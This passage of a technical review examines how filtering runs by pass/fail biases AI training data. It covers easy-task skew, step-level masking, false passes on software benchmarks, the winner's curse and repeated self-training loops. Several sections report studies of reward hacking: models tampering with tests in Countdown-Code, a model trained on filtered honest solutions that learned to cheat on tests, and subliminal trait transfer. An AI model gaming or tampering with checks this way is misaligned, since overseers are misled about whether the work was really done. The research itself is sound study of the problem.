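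Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured the skew toward easier problems on 100 counting problems, each of which a small language model attempted 192 times. The model had solved 34 of the problems at most once in eight earlier attempts, and these hard problems supplied only 595 (7 percent) of the 7,961 passing runs that Chaudhry kept. *DART-Math* (2024) found the same skew in a mathematics dataset that other researchers had built by rejection sampling. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection, but more than half of them had no solution in the resulting dataset, and the rest supplied 10.5 percent of its solutions.

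This skew alone doesn't stop training from raising the average pass rate. If a model always passes a task, its passing runs are a sample of what it already does, so the updates from them cancel out on average. The equation for the first step holds for the pooled data, including easy tasks. But if a developer trains repeatedly on one fixed set of runs, these updates stop cancelling because the model learns the details of those particular runs, and most of the training goes to tasks it could already do.

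A developer could instead keep the same number of passing runs from every task. The first step then raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, so an improvement from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as one from 40 to 80 percent. That may suit a developer who cares more about hard tasks than about the average pass rate. This reweighting still requires at least one passing run from each task.

More attempts can produce successful runs on tasks that had none. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) traces the skew to giving every prompt the same number of attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each problem 2 attempts, then 10 more if both fail, then 100 more if those fail. Under this schedule, a task with a 1 percent pass rate would yield at least one solution about two thirds of the time, compared with about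 one time in ten under the original ten runs. Extra attempts can be very effective in mathematics, where *DART-Math* found that models could eventually produce a correct answer to more than 99 percent of the problems in a standard test set. An agent's run can take much longer than a mathematics answer, so a hundred extra attempts may be impractical.

### Reliable actions and lucky ones

In a given situation, a pass/fail filter favours the more reliable action. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that leads to a pass 90 percent of the time and one that does so 60 percent of the time. Of the passing runs, 60 percent will contain the first action and 40 percent the second. Some runs with the second action passed by luck, but with enough runs, the first action will still be more common among those that passed.

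Training an agent only on its high-scoring runs can lower its average score. Suppose an agent can either take a sure 60 points or gamble for 100, winning one time in five and otherwise scoring 0. The gamble is worth 20 points on average, so an agent that chooses each option half the time averages 40. If the developer keeps only runs that score above 80, every kept run is a winning gamble, and a model trained on them will always gamble and average 20.

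Keeping the best of ten runs causes a milder version of this problem. At least one run will be a winning gamble 65 percent of the time, so the trained model would gamble in about 65 percent of cases and average 34 points, fewer than before training.

Russo describes a filter that avoids this by keeping each run with a probability proportional to its score. The developer would then keep all the winning gambles, none of the losing ones and 60 percent of the sure 60s. Gambles would make up a quarter of the kept runs, and the trained model would score 50 on average.

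Thresholds can still be useful. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which 99 were erratic and averaged 0.5, and one reliably scored close to 0.9. Moderately high thresholds improved the average more than the proportional rule did, because the reliable option nearly always passed them and the others often didn't. Thresholds that were too high lowered the average, because only the erratic options produced scores high enough to keep. The safe range depends on how high a reliable action can score, which the developer may not know in advance.

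Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied this problem in systems such as Decision Transformer, which learn from past runs to predict the action that preceded a desired score. Their simplest example has one safe action that always earns 1 point and two gambles. One gamble earns 1 point half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the past runs contain each action equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 point used that gamble and two thirds used the safe action. A model that imitates those runs averages

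(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17

and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Russo's guarantee still holds here, because imitation does raise the chance of earning 1 point. But that chance takes no account of how much the agent loses when the gamble fails.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about chance events in the environment. Their remedy, ESPER, groups past runs so that a run's group reveals as little as possible about those events. It then replaces each run's score with its group's average, so a lucky gamble gets the average score for gambling. On three games with random elements, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, compared with −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57 for the usual method. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*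 (2026), conditioning on high scores finds the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic or the target score matches what that policy would achieve.

An agent that uses websites and other programs faces this randomness, but a language model answering a question does not, because each word it writes is just added to the text. Suppose a tool times out in half of all runs, and the agent passes 60 percent of the time without a timeout and 10 percent with one. About 14 percent of the passing runs will include a timeout. The model then trains mostly on runs where the tool worked, but imitating them "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it, and the tool will still time out in half of all runs in use.

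### Good and bad steps

Filtering whole runs also treats every step in a run alike. For *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the steps in 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed attempts at software tasks, without telling it which had passed. The model marked 4.1 percent of the steps in passing runs as harmful, and 7.1 percent in failed runs. Both figures are probably too low, because it found only 28 percent of the harmful steps in a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand. After reading 20 runs themselves, the researchers judged that at most 24 percent of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Discarding failed runs therefore loses many useful steps, while training on whole passing runs teaches the agent to imitate the harmful steps in them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) likewise observes that wrong answers often contain several correct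 steps.

With enough runs, these errors would partly average out. If a bad step cuts the chance of passing from 50 to 40 percent, it appears less often among passing runs than among all runs. But this correction is weak, and a developer with only one or two passing runs per task can't rely on it.

Passing runs also contain few examples of an agent recovering from serious mistakes, because runs with serious mistakes usually fail. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, saw this effect in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Their agent, trained on GPT-4's successful purchases, often bought a product from the first page of results even when none there fitted the request. GPT-4 had shown how to move to the next page or go back to the search, but often in runs that failed for other reasons, so the filter had removed those examples.

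Errors in an agent's history can make it less likely to succeed. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured how much of the history consisted of failed actions and the resulting error messages. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 40.1 percent of the time when its history contained no errors and 6.7 percent of the time when failed actions and error messages made up at least 40 percent of it. Harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, which would explain part of the difference. But deleting failed turns from existing histories also improved results, which suggests that the errors themselves do some harm. A developer can train the agent to recover from errors or to make fewer of them.

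### Using the failed runs

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning keeps the failed runs but doesn't train the model to produce their harmful steps. Each step has a weight of 1 or 0 in the training loss, and a harmful step in a failed run gets 0. The step stays in the text the model reads, so the model can still learn from what the agent did next. Slinko and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using runs from a stronger agent, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

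| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing runs | 30.9% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all runs | 29.4% |

Compared with training on everything, ordinary filtering gained 2.4 points and step-level filtering gained 3.7. Step-level filtering therefore beat ordinary filtering by 1.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. With either method, the model solved 45.8 percent of problems at least once in seven attempts, so step-level filtering seems to have made the model more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve. Labelling the 5,000 failed runs cost $660.

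The most surprising result is that training on the failed runs alone raised the model's score from 7 percent to 28.5 percent, most of the improvement that passing runs gave. Masking harmful steps in the passing runs as well lowered the score, possibly because about 40 percent of the steps that Claude marked as harmful in the hand-labelled sample were not harmful.

Lan and colleagues judge the steps in a failed GPT-4 run by restarting their own agent from five evenly spaced points within it. If the agent succeeds from one of those points, GPT-4's steps up to there were probably useful, so the researchers add them to the training data along with the agent's successful ending. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, GPT-4 probably made a mistake in between. The researchers then look for a run that recovered from that mistake and train the agent only on the recovery, leaving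 out everything before it. They keep at most one solution for each starting point, which stops easy tasks from dominating the data.

On WebShop, training on all of GPT-4's runs gave a success rate of 37.2 percent, and training on only its successful runs gave 46.4 percent. Adding the agent's own successes over several rounds, with six attempts per task in each round, raised this to 53.6 percent. The new method reached 58.4 percent with the same number of attempts, and 62.0 percent with more attempts and additional runs from GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. The 4.8-point gain from 53.6 to 58.4 is a fairer measure of the method than the 8.4-point gain to 62.0, which also involved more data. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the method raised success from 62.5 to 68.5 percent.

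The method requires an environment that can be restarted from any point. That is easy in a simulated shop but often impossible once an agent has sent a real email or changed a live database. A single restart can also succeed by luck, so some of the steps the researchers kept may not have helped.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) gets examples of recovery by having the student model begin a task and an expert model take over partway through. The student trains only on the expert's part, so it learns what to do in situations it tends to get into. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 4,961 such runs solved 40.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The training data still excludes every run that failed after the handover, which leaves out the situations that even the expert couldn't recover from.

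Another approach changes the goal to fit what the agent did. In an example from *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet puts a mug on a fridge instead. A second language model reads the run and relabels it as a successful demonstration of "put a mug on a fridge". It also marks which actions contributed to the new goal, and training skips the others. The method relabels successful runs too, since an agent may complete other tasks along the way.

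When Li and colleagues added this to ordinary training on expert demonstrations, success on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms rose from 78.4 to 97.8 percent. With only 800 demonstrations, success rose from 55.2 to 83.6 percent, but only to 58.2 percent without the step that skips irrelevant actions. The average score on WebShop rose less, from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100, probably because each run there can achieve only one goal. The researchers checked 200 of the new labels by hand and found 180 correct. *AgentHER* (2026) uses a stricter test for relabelling failed runs. The agent's observations must support every factual claim in the new goal, and two AI judges must each be confident that the run achieves it.

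Relabelling introduces its own selection, because an agent achieves easy goals by accident more often than hard ones. In the ALFWorld expert demonstrations, tasks that involve putting away one object are about as common as tasks that involve two. After relabelling, the one-object tasks were about twice as common. Tasks that require examining an object made up less than 5 percent of the relabelled data, and the agent trained with 800 demonstrations did worst on them, at about 55 percent. Li and colleagues partly correct for this by giving each relabelled run the weight

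(n / T)^0.8 · n

where n is the number of relevant actions and T the total. Ten relevant actions out of ten give a weight of 10, while two out of ten give about 0.55. Without this weighting, success in unfamiliar rooms fell by 4 to 8 points.

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) aims to prevent errors rather than teach recovery. The method applies to reinforcement learning for agents that write and run Python code. When the code crashes and the agent then fixes it, the method rewrites the history so that the agent appears to have written the working code on the first try. If the two versions of the code are similar, it keeps the agent's original reasoning and swaps only the code. Otherwise it replaces the reasoning too. The reward for a passing run then no longer reinforces the crashing code along with the fix.

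For a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised scores on the AIME mathematics competition from 66.7 to 72.7 percent for the 2024 problems and from 59.4 to 67.1 percent for 2025. The model also gained 3.3 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 5.4 points on the full LiveCodeBench programming test, but only 0.2 on that test's version 6. One weakness is that the rewritten history leaves out the error message the agent read before writing the fix. The model may therefore learn to produce code that it had no way of knowing was needed. Rewriting also removes examples of debugging. When Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, they left 30 percent of the runs unedited to preserve its ability to correct itself.

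### Dropping tasks on which every run agrees

Some reinforcement-learning methods keep failed runs but drop whole tasks. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of runs for each task and gives each run the weight

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Passing runs get positive weights and failed runs get negative ones. If all the runs in a group pass or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a task with pass rate p, the chance that a group of n runs has mixed results is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten runs, the chance is 89 percent for the tasks with pass rates of 80 and 20 percent, and 10 percent for the task with a pass rate of 1 percent.

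When a task has both passing and failing runs, the formula offsets much of the skew towards easy tasks. If eight of ten runs pass, each passing run gets a weight of 0.5, for a total of 4. If two pass, each gets 2, which also totals 4. If only one passes, it gets 3. Under rejection sampling, these three tasks would have contributed eight, two and one examples, respectively.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dropping the uniform groups. Their baseline was a version of REINFORCE that scores each correct mathematics answer +1 and each wrong one −1, with four answers per problem. Leaving out the problems with four wrong answers gave the largest improvement, while leaving out those with four correct answers helped little. A likely reason is that the model can learn what to avoid from four wrong answers, but not what to do instead.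 Leaving out both kinds raised the average score of a small Llama model from 24.2 to 28.5 percent, about the same as GRPO's 28.4. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over simple REINFORCE comes from implicitly leaving out these problems.

Skipping an all-fail group does less damage than deleting the task permanently, because the model may solve the task later in training. Chaudhry removed every problem on which the model had passed all or none of eight attempts. This removed 20 of the 34 hard problems for having no passes, although the model solved at least 15 of those 20 within 192 attempts. With the problems removed, GRPO's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.8 to 77.8 percent. Accuracy on hard test problems fell from 58.0 to 52.7 percent, but that drop may be noise because there were only 100 such problems and three training runs per version.

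Larger groups leave fewer tasks out. In an experiment in *DRIFT* (2026), increasing the group size from 4 to 128 raised the share of groups with mixed results from 35.5 to 85.3 percent and lowered the share in which every run failed from 11.5 to 2.0 percent. Accuracy rose only from 73.1 to 74.5 percent, so the model could have learned little from most of the skipped groups. At a group size of 4, more than half of all groups contained only correct answers.

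### Why developers still filter

Imitating failures can do more damage than discarding them, as the WebShop and SWE-bench results show. Penalising them is also difficult when the runs come from an older version of the model. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a fixed set of runs, the simplest method maximises

(sum of log π over passing runs) − (sum of log π over failed runs)

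The second part has no upper limit. Cutting a failed run's probability from 1 percent to 0.01 percent improves the objective by 4.6, and cutting it to 0.0001 percent adds another 4.6, although by then the model hardly ever produces that run. Training can keep lowering the probabilities of failed runs until the model breaks down. Without the failed runs, the objective has an upper limit and training is stable.

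Le Roux and colleagues propose reducing the penalty for a failed run as the model becomes less likely to produce it. If the current model is a tenth as likely to produce the run as the old model was, the penalty shrinks to a tenth. This let them train on failures without the breakdown, and their model did better on school mathematics problems than it did when trained with several standard methods. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found that negative examples helped to stabilise the training of larger models that judge code. Instability is therefore a problem with particular ways of using failures, and developers can avoid it without discarding every failed run.

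Some failed runs contain no mistake to correct. Penalising a run that failed because a server was down, for example, would discourage actions that may have been right. *Beyond Correctness* reports that improving the quality of the correct answers mattered most in its experiments, while filtering the incorrect ones mainly affected efficiency and stability.

Results differ on how much filtering out failures reduces performance. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers only and reached an average of 56.1 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 56.3 percent for GRPO. The filtered version learned faster at first, but then its answers became less varied, it explored fewer new solutions, and GRPO overtook it.

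Chaudhry found a much larger gap. GRPO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 8 to 11 points, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for each fine-tuned version and only one for GRPO. On hard problems, the original model scored 29.0 percent, the fine-tuned versions 23 to 30 percent, and the GRPO versions 41 to 58 percent. The gap is partly due to the age of the runs used for fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues drew new answers from the current model throughout training, while the fine-tuned versions in Chaudhry's main comparison learned from runs that the original model had produced before training began. When Chaudhry drew new runs for fine-tuning in three rounds, the gap narrowed from 10.9 points to 7.7. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's use of failed runs or from how often it drew new ones, which was at each of its 300 steps.

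## Errors that pass the filter, and repeated filtering

A run can pass its check without having done the task. Suppose that every run that truly succeeds passes, that such runs make up a share q of all runs at a task, and that a further share e are wrong but pass anyway. By Bayes' rule, the false share of the kept runs is

e / (q + e)

If e is 3 percent at every task, false passes gather on the hard ones.

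| Runs that truly succeed | Runs that are wrong but pass | False share of kept runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 3% | 13% |
| 2% | 3% | 60% |

At a task that the model never solves, every kept run is false.

Some remedies for the skew towards easy tasks raise the share of false passes. With 100 runs at each of these three tasks, the filter keeps 111 runs, of which 9 (8 percent) are false. If the developer keeps equal numbers of passing runs from each task, the false share rises to 26 percent. Adding 100 runs at the hardest task doesn't help either, because it would add about two real solutions and three false ones.

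### How often wrong code passes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured false passes on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems from the previous section. From 30 leading agents, they collected the 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the original tests. To strengthen the tests, GPT-5 first wrote new ones for the code that each fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

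The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 20 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. One task was to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of value to text. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers read, 47 used faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), traced 36.4 percent of the patches it judged certainly wrong to faulty changes beyond the fix itself.

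Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests. Even if all rejections on those tasks were ignored, 15 percent of the patches would still count as false. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same fault in tests that come with open-source code, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. A filter built on such tests discards good runs as well as keeping bad ones.

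The false share depends on what counts as correct. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing AI patches. The share that don't work is lower than that, because some rejections concerned style and the agents had no chance to revise their work.

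These results partly test the assumption that e is the same everywhere. Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models that worked only through a command line. The five with the highest scores passed 72 percent of tasks on average, and 23 percent of their passes were false. The five with the lowest scores passed 12 percent, and 27 percent of their passes were false. False passes therefore made up about 16 percent of all runs for the strong models and 3 percent for the weak ones. A wrong patch usually has to be nearly right to pass, which takes skill, so false passes in software may be less concentrated on hard tasks than the table suggests.

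That comparison is between models, but a training filter compares tasks for one model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark where the best agent passed 45.9 percent of tasks, stronger tests lowered average scores by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. False passes therefore probably made up a larger share of passes on the harder benchmark. The evidence is rough, because the 16.5-point figure comes from 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed.

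*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that, on short programming exercises, weaker models' passing solutions were more often wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this link between a model's accuracy and its false-pass rate on newer versions of the exercises.

The results in mathematics fit the table better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions that reached the correct final answer, and found that the share with flawed reasoning rose with the difficulty of the problems. A model can reach a correct number by guessing or by making an unjustified assumption, which may take less skill than writing a nearly correct patch. The readers also counted large jumps in reasoning as flaws, so some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than wrong.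 GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly at spotting the flaws, so a developer couldn't have relied on one of them as a second filter.

Even a small share of false passes can do harm if they have a method in common, because they all train the model toward the same behavior, as errors do when raters all take the same shortcut. Wang (2026) built an environment called Countdown-Code, in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the test that checks its answer. Models learned to tamper from fine-tuning data in which only a small fraction of runs did so.

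### Why the best of n is worse than it looks

When a filter selects answers by score rather than by pass or fail, the selected answers' scores tend to overstate their quality. Suppose a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

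The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner scores about 1.77 × √2 = 2.5 on average. Quality accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average about 1.25 of the winner's score comes from quality and 1.25 from luck.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For other amounts of noise,

winner's average score = κₙ · √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

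winner's average quality = winner's average score · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and noise, and κₙ is the average highest value of n standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16.

Choosing the winner still helps, because a random answer would have an average quality of 0. Under these assumptions, extra candidates never make the choice worse. They can when a reward model is over-optimised, because unfamiliar answers have larger errors and can be chosen over better ones. Even when the assumptions hold, a developer who judges the training data by its scores will think it is twice as good as it is.

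Averaging four scores with independent errors for each answer would cut the noise variance to a quarter. The winner would then score only about 2.0, but its quality would rise to about 1.6. Scoring each answer four times with the same reward model would help much less, because the model would mostly repeat its errors.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions and scored them on a fixed set of questions. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other questions.

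With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In another test, a newer model started from instructions that were already good, and with 16 questions the loop selected almost entirely by luck. The reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed the same on the other.

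These loops selected instructions rather than training data, but the same upward bias arises whenever a developer keeps the best of several noisy scores. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new version, and none reliably improved the outcome of a whole loop. Scoring the first and the current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

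### Clean runs that teach an unwanted habit

Filtered data can mislead a model even when the filter makes no mistakes. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple coding problems. Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to cheat by writing code that treated one input as a special case. The experiment had three steps:

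1. Collect solutions under an instruction that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28 percent of the time.
2. Generate ten solutions per problem, select honest ones, and discard any remaining cheats. An AI judge did most of the checking, and a researcher inspected solutions by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.
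3. Train the model on these solutions without the instruction that encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original model. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. This reasoning included a mention of the test cases in half of the 146 solutions, a stated intention to pass them in 32 percent, and a note that one was wrong in 20 percent. The filter checked only the final code, so this reasoning stayed in the training data. Because the instruction had been removed from the prompt, training on these examples taught the model to reason about passing the tests without being asked. On new problems, this reasoning sometimes led to cheating.

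A commenter on the post suggested that selection between problems might contribute. If the model usually cheats where cheating is easy, the filter would remove those problems and keep ones where the model considers cheating but has little use for it. Generating ten solutions per problem makes this less likely, because most problems would have had at least one honest solution to keep.

The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in, so the effect doesn't require the student to be the model that wrote the data. The researchers had not trained on the code alone, without the reasoning, which would be a useful further test. They had confirmed the effect only on this coding task and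 a multiple-choice version of it, and they thought it was almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data in which a human reader would see no trace of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They told a "teacher" copy of the model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, then trained a "student" copy on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

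When the teacher loved wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned them rose from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. Researchers have offered several explanations:

- Zur and colleagues propose that making a model more likely to produce one token (a word, number or fragment) unavoidably makes some unrelated tokens more likely too, so certain numbers may be tied to certain animals.
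- Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the places where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. Leaving those places out of training removed it.
- Nief and colleagues found that most of the effect came from how the trained student processed the word "Qwen" in its standing instructions, which were the same in training and testing.

The effect is fragile. When the standing instructions were empty at test time, the figure fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Add-ons that were too small or too large produced little or no effect, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

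The coding experiment is therefore the more relevant warning for reward data. The unwanted habit was visible in the text, and filtering on the reasoning could have removed some of it. In both experiments, the developer selected outputs by their content without considering the instruction that produced them. Honest solutions written under pressure to cheat are not a representative sample of the honest solutions the model would write without that pressure.

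### Training each model on the last one's best outputs

Developers often repeat the cycle by training a model on its selected outputs, generating new ones and selecting again. This can also happen unplanned. Users of image generators typically see four pictures and pick one, and their picks end up in datasets that train later models.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop. In each round, the model generates K outputs and a user picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. The next model learns to imitate the picks. If K is large and the imitation is perfect, an output's probability changes from p_t(x) to

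p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r under p_t)

After t rounds, the probability is proportional to p₀(x) · e^{t · r(x)}. RLHF with the KL penalty would reach the same policy with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs are therefore equivalent to training with β = 0.1, even though nobody has fitted a reward model or chosen a β.

Repeated filtering turns users' weak preferences into strong ones in the model's output. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often and users prefer the first 52.5 percent of the time, a lead of 0.1 in reward. The first style makes up 73 percent of the output after 10 rounds and more than 99 percent after 50.

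Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, increases every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The variance shrinks to zero as the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward. In theory, differences that users don't care about survive, because two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative shares. With limited data, such differences can disappear by chance. If a style makes up 0.1 percent of the output and the developer keeps 2,500 examples, there is an 8 percent chance that none of them has that style, in which case the next model would have no examples of it to learn from.

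The researchers tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They generated 50,000 pictures per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated pictures within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven.

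Mixing original data into every round limits the narrowing. If original data makes up half the training set, no kind of output can fall below half its original share. In the example with two styles, the preferred one would settle at about 52.5 percent instead of replacing the other. On CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues used two parts original data to one part selected pictures. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

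Ferbach and colleagues' proof that the model stays close to its starting point applies only if original data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the mix when users choose from K pictures, which means more than three quarters for four pictures. Original data also preserves outputs that users disliked, so it limits improvement as well as loss of variety.

Later work varies the assumptions about who does the selecting. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) again found that the preferred class grew each round on CIFAR-10. Adding real pictures pulled the output back towards the real mix, but a small amount didn't protect the model from people who selected maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change in response to what the model shows them. Preferences can then drift as variety shrinks, and the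 loop no longer maximises the reward that users started with. The paper's experiments cover text from GPT-2, a small early language model, as well as pictures.

Repeated filtering doesn't remove false passes. In the task where 2 percent of runs truly succeed and 3 percent pass falsely, if the check always gives the same verdict on the same kind of run, a model that perfectly imitated the kept runs would pass every time. Real successes would make up 40 percent of its runs, a large improvement on 2 percent, but further rounds would add nothing because the filter would keep every run.

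A lender that retrains its scorecard on accepted borrowers is in a similar loop, but it finds out about its mistakes. A bad borrower who gets a loan eventually defaults, and the default enters the records, whereas an output that wrongly passes the filter stays in the data as a success. The lender can also add each year's loans to its earlier records, while a model trained only on its latest selected outputs loses that history.

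People similar to those the lender rejects also keep applying, so the lender can approve a few at random, as Monedo did. But when a model stops producing a kind of answer, the developer has to get such answers from somewhere else, such as the original data, an older model or a person.

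## Which corrections carry over to reward data

A rejected loan has no outcome to record, but a developer who stores discarded answers and runs can have someone judge them at any time. This makes some of the older corrections much easier to use on reward data and others unnecessary. Storing outputs doesn't help with users who have left or with answers that no model produced.

### Reweighting

To estimate an average over all N cases from the labelled ones, inverse propensity weighting uses

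estimate = (1/N) · Σ Yᵢ / eᵢ

The sum covers the labelled cases, Yᵢ is the outcome of case i, and eᵢ is its propensity. During training, each case's loss can be multiplied by the same weight, 1/eᵢ. The method needs accurate propensities, overlap, and labels that are missing at random.

A developer that samples answers from its own model can log the exact probability of each answer, which a lender can't do for a loan officer's decisions. The log is complete only if it also covers any later selection of pairs to show raters. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the original model's probability for every answer, and many datasets mix answers from several models.

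Even exact weights can be too noisy to use. In language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. This removes most of the noise, but also most of the correction. On a summarisation task, their 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for standard RLHF. But they had also changed the KL penalty to measure drift from a more recent policy. In a separate single-run test, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent, so about two thirds of that gain came without any reweighting.

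Reweighting the comparisons cannot recover an answer that never appears in them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no explicit signal to make a good answer more likely if the comparisons don't include it. DPO can also fail when every answer is included. In a three-answer example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), it can teach the model the right preference, teach it the opposite or leave it unchanged, depending on how often raters compared each pair.

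Developers can create known propensities by adding a lottery to a decision. In the earlier hiring example, 701 of 1,000 applicants pass a ten-question test, and a dissenting group falls from 30 percent of applicants to 7 percent of raters. Suppose the developer also hires a random tenth of the 299 who fail and gives their judgements ten times the weight. About 25 of these hires come from the dissenting group. Together with the 50 members who passed, they give the group a weighted size of about 50 + 250 = 300, which restores its original share. This works even if the members who passed are unusually close to the developer's views, because only chance decides which of the others get in. However, the lottery also admits careless applicants, and their judgements get ten times the weight too.

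A developer could keep a tenth of failed runs and give each one ten times the weight. This would help train a reward model or measure how often a check is wrong. It makes no sense for a developer who only wants to imitate successes, because it would bring back the failures that the filter is meant to remove.

Developers can't run such a lottery on chatbot users' willingness to react, so those propensities remain unknown.

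### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model g's predictions of the outcome for every case, then uses the weighted labelled cases to correct them:

estimate = average over all cases of [g(X) + S · (Y − g(X)) / e(X)]

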